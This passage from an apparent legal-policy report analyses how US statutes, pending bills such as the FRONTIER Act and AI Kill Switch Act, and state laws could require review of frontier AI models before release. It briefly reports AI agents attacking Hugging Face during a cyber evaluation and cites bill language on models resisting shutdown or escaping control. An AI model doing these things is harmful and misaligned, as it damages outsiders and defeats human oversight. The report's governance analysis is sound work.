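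The D.C. Circuit has been reluctant to treat practical pressure as a legal consequence. In *National Association of Home Builders v. Norton* (2005), builders argued that federal recommendations on how to survey land for a rare butterfly were mandatory in practice. The court found no final action because landowners had no legal duty to follow them. The same court was more receptive in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), where the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on monitoring air pollution read like a set of orders and agency officials treated it as binding.

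A plaintiff would therefore look for written instructions and evidence that officials enforce them. The August framework might supply both if it became public and turned out to use mandatory language, but its secrecy makes that harder to prove.

It is also uncertain whether an agency made the request. The president is not an agency, and neither are some of the White House offices that mainly advise him. The Office of Science and Technology Policy might be one, since the D.C. Circuit held in *Soucie v. David* (1971) that its predecessor was. The Commerce Department certainly is, so a plaintiff would do better to challenge its part in the July clearance.

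NEPA also excludes private projects with minimal federal involvement, which seems to cover a review that the developer can ignore. The exclusion fits badly if, as the Center for American Progress says, officials controlled the outcome. But a plaintiff would have to prove that control while the government and OpenAI both insisted that the company had acted voluntarily. The plaintiff would also have to connect the release to a change in the physical environment.

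If a developer refuses a request to hold back a release, officials must either let the release go ahead or find a legal power to stop it. A formal order would at least give the company something to challenge in court, though its chances would depend on the power officials chose, and export orders are especially hard to challenge. An official who wants to avoid court review is therefore safest keeping the request informal for as long as the developer keeps agreeing.

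### Coercion after *NRA v. Vullo*

The First Amendment can apply even without a formal order. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered the conduct of Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator. After the 2018 mass shooting at a school in Parkland, Florida, she allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups, especially the National Rifle Association (NRA). She also publicly urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the NRA.

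The justices held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten government action to punish or suppress speech. Vullo's lawful power to penalise the insurers for real violations did not change this. By the same reasoning, BIS could not use export licence requirements as a threat against a developer's speech, even though it can lawfully impose them.

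To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive. The evidence about GPT-5.6 is mixed. Lutnick had just shown his power over a developer's business, and OpenAI's explanation suggests it thought refusing would delay the release further. But the public accounts describe a request without a threat, and Altman called the talks collaborative.

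Michael's interview is much better evidence of coercion, because he named a penalty and said what would trigger it. But he spoke more than three months after GPT-5.6's general release, so the interview isn't evidence of why OpenAI complied in June. It could still matter a great deal to a developer that receives a request in 2027.

The harder part of a *Vullo* claim would be showing that officials wanted to suppress speech. The NRA said the regulator had targeted it for its views on guns. Officials asked OpenAI to limit its model because of what it could do to computer networks, and nobody has resolved whether releasing a model is speech. If it isn't, threatening a developer into delaying a release may be unfair, or even beyond the officials' statutory powers, but *Vullo* doesn't forbid it. The claim would be much stronger if officials withheld approval until a developer changed its model's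 political answers or stopped criticising the government.

A developer with a good claim might still not sue. OpenAI had its general release within two weeks and needed the government's goodwill for its next model. A customer left off the list of 20 companies would have had more reason to complain, but would have needed to show that officials, rather than OpenAI, had excluded it. Winning damages would also be difficult. In 2025, after the NRA's case returned to the Second Circuit, the court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A court can still order officials to stop despite that immunity, so a developer would do best to sue while the threat is still holding back its model.

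## Writing the trigger into a new law

Congress can require a developer to undergo review even if the developer wants nothing from the government and would refuse a voluntary request. The Constitution's Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate interstate and foreign commerce, so a statute could make training or releasing a frontier model the trigger, with no grant, contract or export involved. The major questions objection would largely disappear because the statute would grant the power explicitly. The First Amendment would still limit the law, especially if developers needed official permission before a release.

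### Congress's power over a private training run

The Supreme Court reads the Commerce Clause broadly when the activity is economic. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), it held that Congress could ban marijuana that a Californian grew at home for her own medical use. She sold nothing and her plants never left the state, but the Court thought that home growing as a whole could affect the national market. Under the same clause, it would be much easier to justify regulating a company that spends billions of dollars on chips and sells access to its model in every state.

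A challenger would cite two rulings against Congress. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because having a gun there isn't economic activity. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices said the Commerce Clause doesn't let Congress make people buy health insurance, since that would force them into a market. Neither ruling helps a commercial developer much, because the developer is already in the market and can avoid review by not building the model. A university that trained a large model and gave it away would have a better argument, though probably not a winning one after *Raich*.

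The most detailed proposal of 2026 is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Its definitions include the constitutional basis for the bill, covering developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and models "made available or used" in such commerce. The second phrase may be narrower than the Constitution requires. A developer could argue that nobody has yet used a model still in training, although other parts of the bill clearly aim to cover development. Congress could remove the doubt by adding models that a company intends to use or sell.

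### A licence or a duty

Congress could create a federal decision where none exists now by forbidding developers to release a covered model without a licence. An agency would have to consider a study before granting one. The developer would submit its test results and release plan. The agency would publish what it safely could, invite comments, and then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. NEPA might add little because it concerns the physical environment, so Congress would need to list the risks and alternatives the study must cover. Congress could also exempt the licence from NEPA, as it did for Clean Air Act permits, to avoid overlapping reviews.

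Congress would also have to decide what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If the licence takes effect automatically, an understaffed agency will let models through without review. But if the developer has to keep waiting, officials can block a model by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise would allow the agency one short extension if it gives written reasons. After that, it would have to persuade a judge to stop the release.

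The other way is to put the duty on the developer. The law would require it to test its model, publish the results and perhaps hire an outside reviewer, with penalties if it didn't. No official would have to approve the release, so the developer could keep to its own schedule. But a developer could honestly report an alarming result and release the model anyway. Under NEPA, an agency can also go ahead with a project after reporting alarming results, but here the company deciding whether to release the model would profit from doing so.

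Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. The statement covers the company rather than a particular model, and lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. This registration requirement resembles a licence, but it gives officials no power to reject a complete statement because a model is dangerous. It therefore has the same weakness as the land disclosures in *Flint Ridge*. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or about five seconds of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year.

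A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) comes closer to a licence. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. But release would depend on taking part in the programme, not on the results. To turn the bill into a licensing law, Congress would have to say which results prevent a release and who decides.

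### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act mostly follows the second route, and it places more duties on larger companies. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model by the time the model is released. The report must include any catastrophic risk assessments made under the developer's safety plan.

A developer that has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An outside auditor checks each year whether the company has followed the plan. The company must also send the Commerce Department a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from its internal use of its models. These summaries would give officials some information about the months before a release.

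The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire an "independent verification organization", a private reviewer licensed by the department. At least every six months, the reviewer reports on whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk narrowly, excluding job losses and political bias. A single incident must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also help with a weapon, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or escape control.

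Suppose a reviewer reports to a company and the department on March 1 that the company's safeguards against helping someone make a pathogen are inadequate. The company has until March 15 to tell the reviewer what it will do, and the reviewer has another week to say whether that is enough. By March 31 the company must publish a redacted copy of the report. The bill's section on reviewers sets fines for breaking the procedure, but none for failing the test or rejecting the reviewer's advice. The department might be able to require corrections through its own rules. The company could release its model on March 2 if that complied with its published plan and the commerce secretary didn't intervene.

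The fines are small for a leading developer. Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day, or about 0.6 per cent of daily revenue for a company with $65 billion in annual revenue. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 proposed penalties that are linked to global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. Developers would find such penalties harder to treat as a business expense.

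The bill's thresholds also leave gaps. A start-up that spent $5 billion on training but had no revenue would fall into the lowest tier, because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending. Anthropic's framework avoids this gap by covering companies that meet either test, and it starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The bill would let the department raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with much less computing, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

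### Who can stop a dangerous model

The FRONTIER Act gives the commerce secretary power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court in Washington. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received the export letter in June.

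The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still try to use export controls on other grounds. The June letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, so a similar letter might be possible.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the homeland security secretary order an AI system shut down, or order a lesser measure, after deciding that an incident had occurred. Qualifying incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage, and a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction. The bill covers companies that sell access to a system whose training would cost more than $100 million in rented computing,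 if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to shut the system down, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

The bill doesn't require a developer to study a model before release. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could be a serious gap. In the most alarming incident of the summer, OpenAI's agents attacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) notes that lawmakers proposed several bills after the attack. METR, an AI testing organisation that investigated it, reported that it happened during a cyber evaluation. The government could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the test stopped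 being controlled once the agents attacked a real company. Congress could settle the question by covering incidents in any test that affects outsiders.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress in October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, and undergo regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but could not order a halt on its own. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic's June framework also listed AI that speeds up dangerous research, but the draft bill doesn't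 include this as a ground for halting a model.

Anthropic, which lost access to its foreign customers within hours in June, has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval before an order takes effect. The requirement would also help the law survive a free speech challenge. But judges rarely have the expertise to assess whether a model can design a pathogen, and the department might have to reveal secret evidence to persuade one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer can challenge the order only after it takes effect, which is safer if the danger is real but does more harm if it isn't. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who co-wrote the survey of existing powers, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

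In September, Senate negotiators were considering a proposal stricter than a reporting duty but looser than a licence. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. This would let officials check a developer's claims without approving every release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned to ban superintelligence permanently rather than have it reviewed.

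### How states have drafted their triggers

California uses both approaches. The California Environmental Quality Act, the state's counterpart to NEPA, applies when a state or local agency makes a discretionary decision about a project. In *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors* (1972), the state's supreme court held that this includes private projects that need a permit. A county that can refuse permission for a data centre may therefore have to study the centre's effects. Routine permits that officials must grant to any qualified applicant are exempt. The state law is stricter than NEPA because it generally requires agencies to adopt feasible ways to reduce serious environmental harm before approving a project.

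But no California agency approves training runs, so the environmental law doesn't cover them. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It didn't create an approval process for training runs.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also bind developers directly. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. The ban shows that a law could limit what developers may release without setting up a licensing office. But the developer would judge the risk first, and a court might not decide whether that judgment was right until after the harm.

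States, unlike Congress, are also limited by the Supreme Court's reading of the Commerce Clause, which prevents them from discriminating against, or sometimes unduly burdening, trade with other states. A developer could challenge a state law on that ground, but such challenges became harder to win after *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

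Congress could override the state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, and its drafters had the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. Anthropic's draft would also override some state rules. If Congress passed a weak law with a broad override, developers might face less review than they do now.

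### Delay, lawsuits and control

Licensing every release would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. Even a short NEPA assessment can take a year, which would be too long for a product that its developer may replace within months. The FRONTIER Act requires a new report after a "substantial modification", which can include adding a feature. A licensing law with the same definition might require the developer to get permission for each such change. Congress could limit the delay by giving most models a 30-day check and reserving a longer study for those that do badly.

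Lawsuits could delay releases further if Congress let anyone challenge a study, as NEPA does in practice. The FRONTIER Act leaves enforcement of its reporting duties to the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general. That protects developers from lawsuits by opponents who want to stop AI altogether, but independent researchers also couldn't force a company to correct a poor report.

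Congress could let members of the public sue for missing information without letting them block the model. A court could then order a company to publish a missing safety report while its model stayed on sale. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue because they could not get information that they believed the law required a lobbying group to disclose. Someone who wanted a missing safety report might have a similar claim, and would not need to show that the model threatened a particular place. Such claims have become harder because courts in later cases have asked what harm the missing information caused.

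The companies under review might also gain too much influence over the reviewers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer chooses and pays its own verification organisation, so a strict organisation might lose customers. The department could revoke a reviewer's licence for poor work and order extra assessments to check its findings. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Anthropic's draft would let companies pay evaluators directly as long as the pay didn't depend on the results. That rule is useful, but a company could still hire a different evaluator next time. It would be safer for the government to collect a fee from developers and assign the evaluators itself.

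Rasser proposes a permanent AI security review agency. He accepts that industry could capture such an agency or politicians could misuse it, but thinks the present system is worse. He argues that in June, officials acted on one company's unverified claims about a competitor's product. A public agency with its own experts could at least check such claims. His argument is convincing only if the agency can pay enough to hire those experts, since the companies it reviews would be competing for them.

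A president could also use a licensing law to reward friendly companies and punish critics. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the detailed tests secret, much as the export rules published limits on encryption strength. A journalist could then notice if officials had exempted a favoured company.

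The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons for a final emergency order, but it leaves the decision to the commerce secretary, a political appointee. The secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement. The secretary would also appoint the under secretary, without a Senate vote.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to be able to override restrictions. But under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A stronger safeguard would be to make each restriction expire after a few months unless Congress extends it.

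### Prospects in the new Congress

The House didn't vote on the FRONTIER Act before the midterm elections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought his AI bills could get a combined floor vote in December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, when the new members take office, will expire and have to be reintroduced.

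Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would still need four Republican senators. They might get them, because members of both parties support requiring frontier developers to have a plan for managing risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

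President Trump's veto is a bigger obstacle. He said in September that existing law gave the government adequate tools. As Wiblin, a podcast host at the non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join them.

Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as incident reporting and kill switches, might attract such majorities. Congress could also attach AI provisions to the annual defence bill or a funding bill, which a president is more reluctant to veto. A reporting duty would fit into one of these bills more easily than a licensing system, which would need a large new office and probably divide both parties.

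State governments may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more states in November, and many of their candidates had promised to regulate data centres and digital surveillance. If more states pass their own frontier AI laws, developers will have a stronger reason to accept federal duties in exchange for one national standard. Overriding the state laws would be the hardest part of that bargain, because Democrats in Congress have mostly resisted weakening them.

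## Comparing the hooks on two example developers

The two developers in this section are invented. Each plans to release a frontier model in November 2028, after a training run of 2 × 10^26 computing operations, twice the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Such a run would take about 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips 120 days at 40 per cent of their top speed.

Developer A sells access to a closed model in most countries. It earns $20 billion a year, $8 billion of it abroad, and has spent $30 billion on AI in the past three years. About a fifth of its researchers are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. It has no large foreign owner, rents its chips from an American cloud provider, and holds a federal contract worth $200 million over two years.

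Developer B owns its chips and its data centre, which stands on private land. It takes no federal money, and all its staff are citizens or permanent residents. It earns $800 million a year from other software and has spent $4 billion on AI in the past three years. It plans to publish its new model's weights for anyone to download.

### The hooks side by side

The table applies the five questions to both developers under the law as of early December 2026. "S" marks an answer settled by a statute, a rule or order in force, or a court ruling. "P" marks a prediction, which includes every answer about a rule or bill that isn't in force. All cost entries are estimates.

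| Hook | Covers A? | Covers B? | Can officials refuse? | When it first applies | Cost of avoiding it | Would it survive in court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal land lease | No (S) | No (S) | Yes, the lease (S) | Before construction (S) | Low: build on private land | Probably, for a testing term in a new lease (P) |
| Research grants and computing time | No (S) | No (S) | Yes, the award (S) | Usually before training (S) | Low: pay privately | Probably for the funded model, less likely for all models (P) |
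| Government purchases | Yes, the model it sells to agencies (S) | No (S) | Yes, the purchase (S) | At award or delivery (S) | Low: $100 million a year for A | Probably for the purchased model, less likely for all models (P) |
| Cloud customer checks (proposed) | Basic account details only (P) | No (P) | Not because of a model's risks (P) | When A books chips (P) | Moderate: own the chips | Probably for foreign customers, doubtful for American ones (P) |
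| Export licence for unpublished weights (no rule enforced) | Yes, through foreign staff and servers (P) | No, while its staff are all American (P) | Yes (S) | When a foreign person first gets the weights (P) | High: A loses foreign researchers | Probably (P) |
| Export licence for customers' access | Yes, on the disputed theory of June 2026 (P) | No, because it publishes (S) | Yes (S) | At release (P) | High: $8 billion a year for A | Uncertain (P) |
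| Defense Production Act questionnaire | Yes, while the power lasts (S) | Yes, while the power lasts (S) | No (S) | Whenever officials ask, even before training (P) | High: a fine or prison | Probably for existing facts, doubtful for new studies (P) |
| Defense Production Act rationing of chips | Possibly (P) | Possibly (P) | Yes, in theory (P) | Before training (P) | High: no chips for the run | Probably not (P) |
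| Voluntary White House review | Only if A agrees (S) | Reportedly not (P) | No (S) | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model (S) | Unclear: A risks an export order | A court may find no decision to review (P) |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, in the top tier (P) | Yes, in the middle tier (P) | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk (P) | Before training (P) | High: stop building frontier models | Probably (P) |
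| New licensing law | Yes (P) | Yes (P) | Yes (P) | When Congress chooses (P) | High: no lawful release | Probably, with free speech the main risk (P) |

The last column contains predictions because no court has ruled on using any of these hooks to review a model. The settled answers are mostly about which developers a hook covers and what officials can refuse, so a drafter can check those two points before arguing about the constitution.

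For A, export licensing is the only existing power that is both costly to avoid and reasonably likely to let officials say no. A earns 80 times as much each year from foreign customers as from its federal contract. But officials could weaken this leverage by using it. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) warns businesses abroad that they could lose access to the most advanced American AI tools. If officials repeatedly threatened A's exports, some of those businesses would find other suppliers, and A would have less foreign revenue to protect.

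The row on grants could change soon. According to Legal 500, the September funding law bars the Office of Management and Budget from finalizing its proposed changes to the federal rules on financial assistance until December 11. Those changes could not add a model review requirement before then, and the requirement would still not apply to developer A or developer B.

### Developer A's model from site to release

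Suppose A's model has the following history.

- March 2027: A's cloud provider leases private land for a data centre. A testing term in a federal lease would first apply here, but there is no federal lease. If the provider has to fill a stream, its Army Corps permit may trigger a NEPA review of the site.
- January 2028: A books the chips. The cloud rule would first apply here if the Commerce Department had finished it, and A would give its name and payment details. BIS could also send a questionnaire about the planned run.
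- April to July 2028: A trains the model. If BIS controlled unpublished weights, A would need a licence before a foreign researcher could open the first saved copy.
- August to October 2028: A's engineers use the model to write code while its testers look for dangerous abilities. The voluntary White House review first applies in October, when the model is nearly ready.
- November 2028: A releases the model. The contract clause first applies when A supplies it to the agency, and a licence requirement for access first applies when foreign customers log in.

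No rule now in force requires A to submit a study of its model before training ends. The purchase clause and the voluntary review both come after training, as did the government's interventions over Fable and GPT-5.6 in June 2026. The reporting duty President Biden imposed would have applied earlier, but it is no longer in force.

The timing matters most in August and September, when A's model is finished, thieves could copy it, and hundreds of engineers may rely on it, but no rule requires officials to know what it can do. An export order might apply earlier than the timeline suggests. Mayer Brown notes that, on a broad reading of the letter to Anthropic, a company could need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI infrastructure. On that reading, A would need licences from April onward. But A would have to learn this from a private letter, and BIS would be restricting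 work on a model that nobody could test yet.

### What still reaches Developer B

B has no lease, grant, contract or cloud account that officials could put conditions on. Any permits it needs concern the building. The export rules generally exclude published software, and the White House framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview they gave other companies, so B may not know what standard A has to meet.

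The Defense Production Act's power to collect information does cover B. An AI survey would not be entirely new, since Bullock and colleagues found that BIS had last assessed the American AI industry in 1994. They also note that when Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H.W. Bush said that using it in peacetime to collect data on industry would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners. B's lawyers would quote his remark, though it doesn't bind a court.

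Suppose BIS sends B a questionnaire in September 2028 and B reports that its model gave novices useful help with a pathogen. Officials can ask B to wait, but they can't use the questionnaire to stop the upload.

They might then turn to the export rule on Americans' conduct, which CSET suggested using against misuse of published models. The rule bars unlicensed "support" for certain weapons programmes and defines support broadly enough to include any service that a person knows may assist a forbidden use. BIS can send is-informed letters under this rule too. Bullock and colleagues report an argument that giving people access to a model could sometimes count as support. BIS could therefore warn B by letter before the upload that publication might help someone make a biological weapon.

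This is the most interesting existing power over B, but it is probably unreliable. B wouldn't know of any particular weapon-maker among the people who downloaded its model, and a letter forbidding B to publish would look very much like a prior restraint. The theory seems much stronger if B knowingly helps one suspicious user than if it posts a file for everyone.

The Federal Trade Commission could act against different harms. Bullock and colleagues explain that it can bring a case against a company that gives others "the means and instrumentalities" for deception. If B's own tests showed that criminals could easily use its model for fraud, the commission could argue that releasing the model without safeguards was unlawful.

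State law may require more of B than federal law does. California's SB 53 places its most extensive requirements on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so B would have to publish a safety plan if the law applies to it. The state has no power to block the release. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad, which is plausible while Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

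The FRONTIER Act would go further. B's revenue and spending would put it in the middle tier, and the commerce secretary's emergency power would cover its model. That power would be valuable the day before the upload but would do little a week after it.

Whether a new law covers B could depend on how Congress defines the trigger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes basing regulation on the large companies that build the most powerful models, because officials would find it hard to keep the criteria for dangerous models up to date. Financial and insurance regulation already works this way. A law based on spending would cover B, but one that applied only to companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue would not, even though B's model took as much computing to train as A's.

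Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments need institutions that can make and carry out rules, and gives registration of frontier models as an example. With a register, officials would at least know that B exists and what it is training.

### A questionnaire with a purchase clause

No existing hook does everything, so a president might combine two. In the first combination, BIS sends A and B the same questionnaire about their planned training runs in January 2028, and another about their test results in September. The agency that holds A's contract also adds a clause requiring a study 30 days before A supplies a new model. The study must compare at least three release plans, including one that delays the release.

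The questionnaire gives officials facts early and covers Developer B. The clause adds the power to demand new work. The Defense Production Act probably can't compel Developer A to devise and compare release plans, but a buyer can ask for that comparison as part of its purchase.

Each also provides a check on the other. Suppose A tells BIS in September that its testers got around a safeguard against cyberattacks, but leaves this out of the study in October. If the clause includes A's consent to share its answers to BIS, the agency can compare the documents and refuse the model. A would also risk a False Claims Act case if it had certified that the study was complete. Without that consent, the agency might never see the answer to BIS.

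This combination still doesn't let anyone stop a release. If the agency rejects A's model on October 30, A can still sell it to everyone else in November. B can publish its weights the same week it honestly answers both questionnaires.

### An export rule with testing before release

In the second combination, BIS publishes a rule that requires a licence before a foreign person gets the unpublished weights of a model above a stated threshold. Developer A may let named foreign researchers work on the model under security conditions. Before allowing wider access, it must give its study to CAISI, which has 30 days to test the model.

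The export rule includes a power to refuse, which the voluntary review lacks, and it first applies to A in April, not October. A developer could also read the rule in advance. The testing provides the evidence that the House members asked for after the letter to Anthropic.

However, A could avoid much of it because its customers never receive the weights. If A served foreign customers from computers in the United States and its foreign researchers already had permission, it could release the model worldwide without submitting the study. BIS could prevent this by making the study a condition of the researchers' permission. A would have a strong reason to comply, because a fifth of its research staff would need that permission. A court might ask how a condition on public release relates to the danger of a researcher taking the weights abroad.

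The rule would also have to address companies sharing models with foreign governments. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the White House framework prevents this. Developer A might want British officials to test its model before it goes on sale in London. A drafter could add an exception for approved foreign testers, but BIS would have to decide which ones to trust.

Neither combination gives officials a reliable way to stop B. B has no foreign staff, so the export rule does not apply, and it sells nothing to an agency. If B hired a foreign engineer, the rule would apply to its weights during training but stop applying once B published them, which would give B a reason to publish sooner.

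### Checks before relying on a hook

A drafter can test a proposed hook by answering these questions in writing before choosing the details of the study.

1. Which official can refuse what? The answer should quote the words of the statute. If the official can only receive a complete form, the hook has the same weakness as the land disclosures in *Flint Ridge*.
2. Which leading developers need the benefit? The drafter should list them by name and include at least one that resembles B.
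3. What would each developer lose by declining, compared with the cost of the likely delay?
4. On what date will officials have read the study? The drafter should count back from the release and leave time for a second round of questions.
5. Can officials require new tests and a comparison of release plans, or only existing records?
6. When does the power expire, and which court would hear a challenge?
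7. Can a developer tell from public documents whether the review covers its model?

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) set December 11 as the expiry date for both the Defense Production Act and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. If both lapsed, BIS could lose the legal basis for its questionnaire just as Developer A became more nervous about volunteering the same facts.

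De Mooy says a proper governance process differs from official discretion in having published thresholds, fixed deadlines, understandable outcomes and accountability. If an agency can't publish even the threshold, a developer like B may not learn that it needed a review until after it has released the model.

Once the hook is in use, officials should watch which developers decline the benefit. If only one of 20 suppliers declines, but that supplier is A, the agency may have 19 careful studies and none of a frontier model. A developer also declines part of the bargain if it moves its government work into a subsidiary and the review no longer covers the parent company's models.

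The agency's record will show whether it can refuse approval. A year without refusals doesn't prove that the hook has failed, because developers may have fixed problems to get approval. But it is a bad sign if no study that year led to a delay, a new safeguard or a narrower release. It is worse if officials find a serious danger and can only phone the company.

Officials can check whether studies arrive too late by comparing each submission date with the dates when the developer gave the model to its own staff, promised it to customers and released it. If A submits its study after announcing a launch date, the study's comparison of release plans is probably a formality. Lateness is a bigger problem for B, because even a day after publication, people will have downloaded copies that B can't recall.
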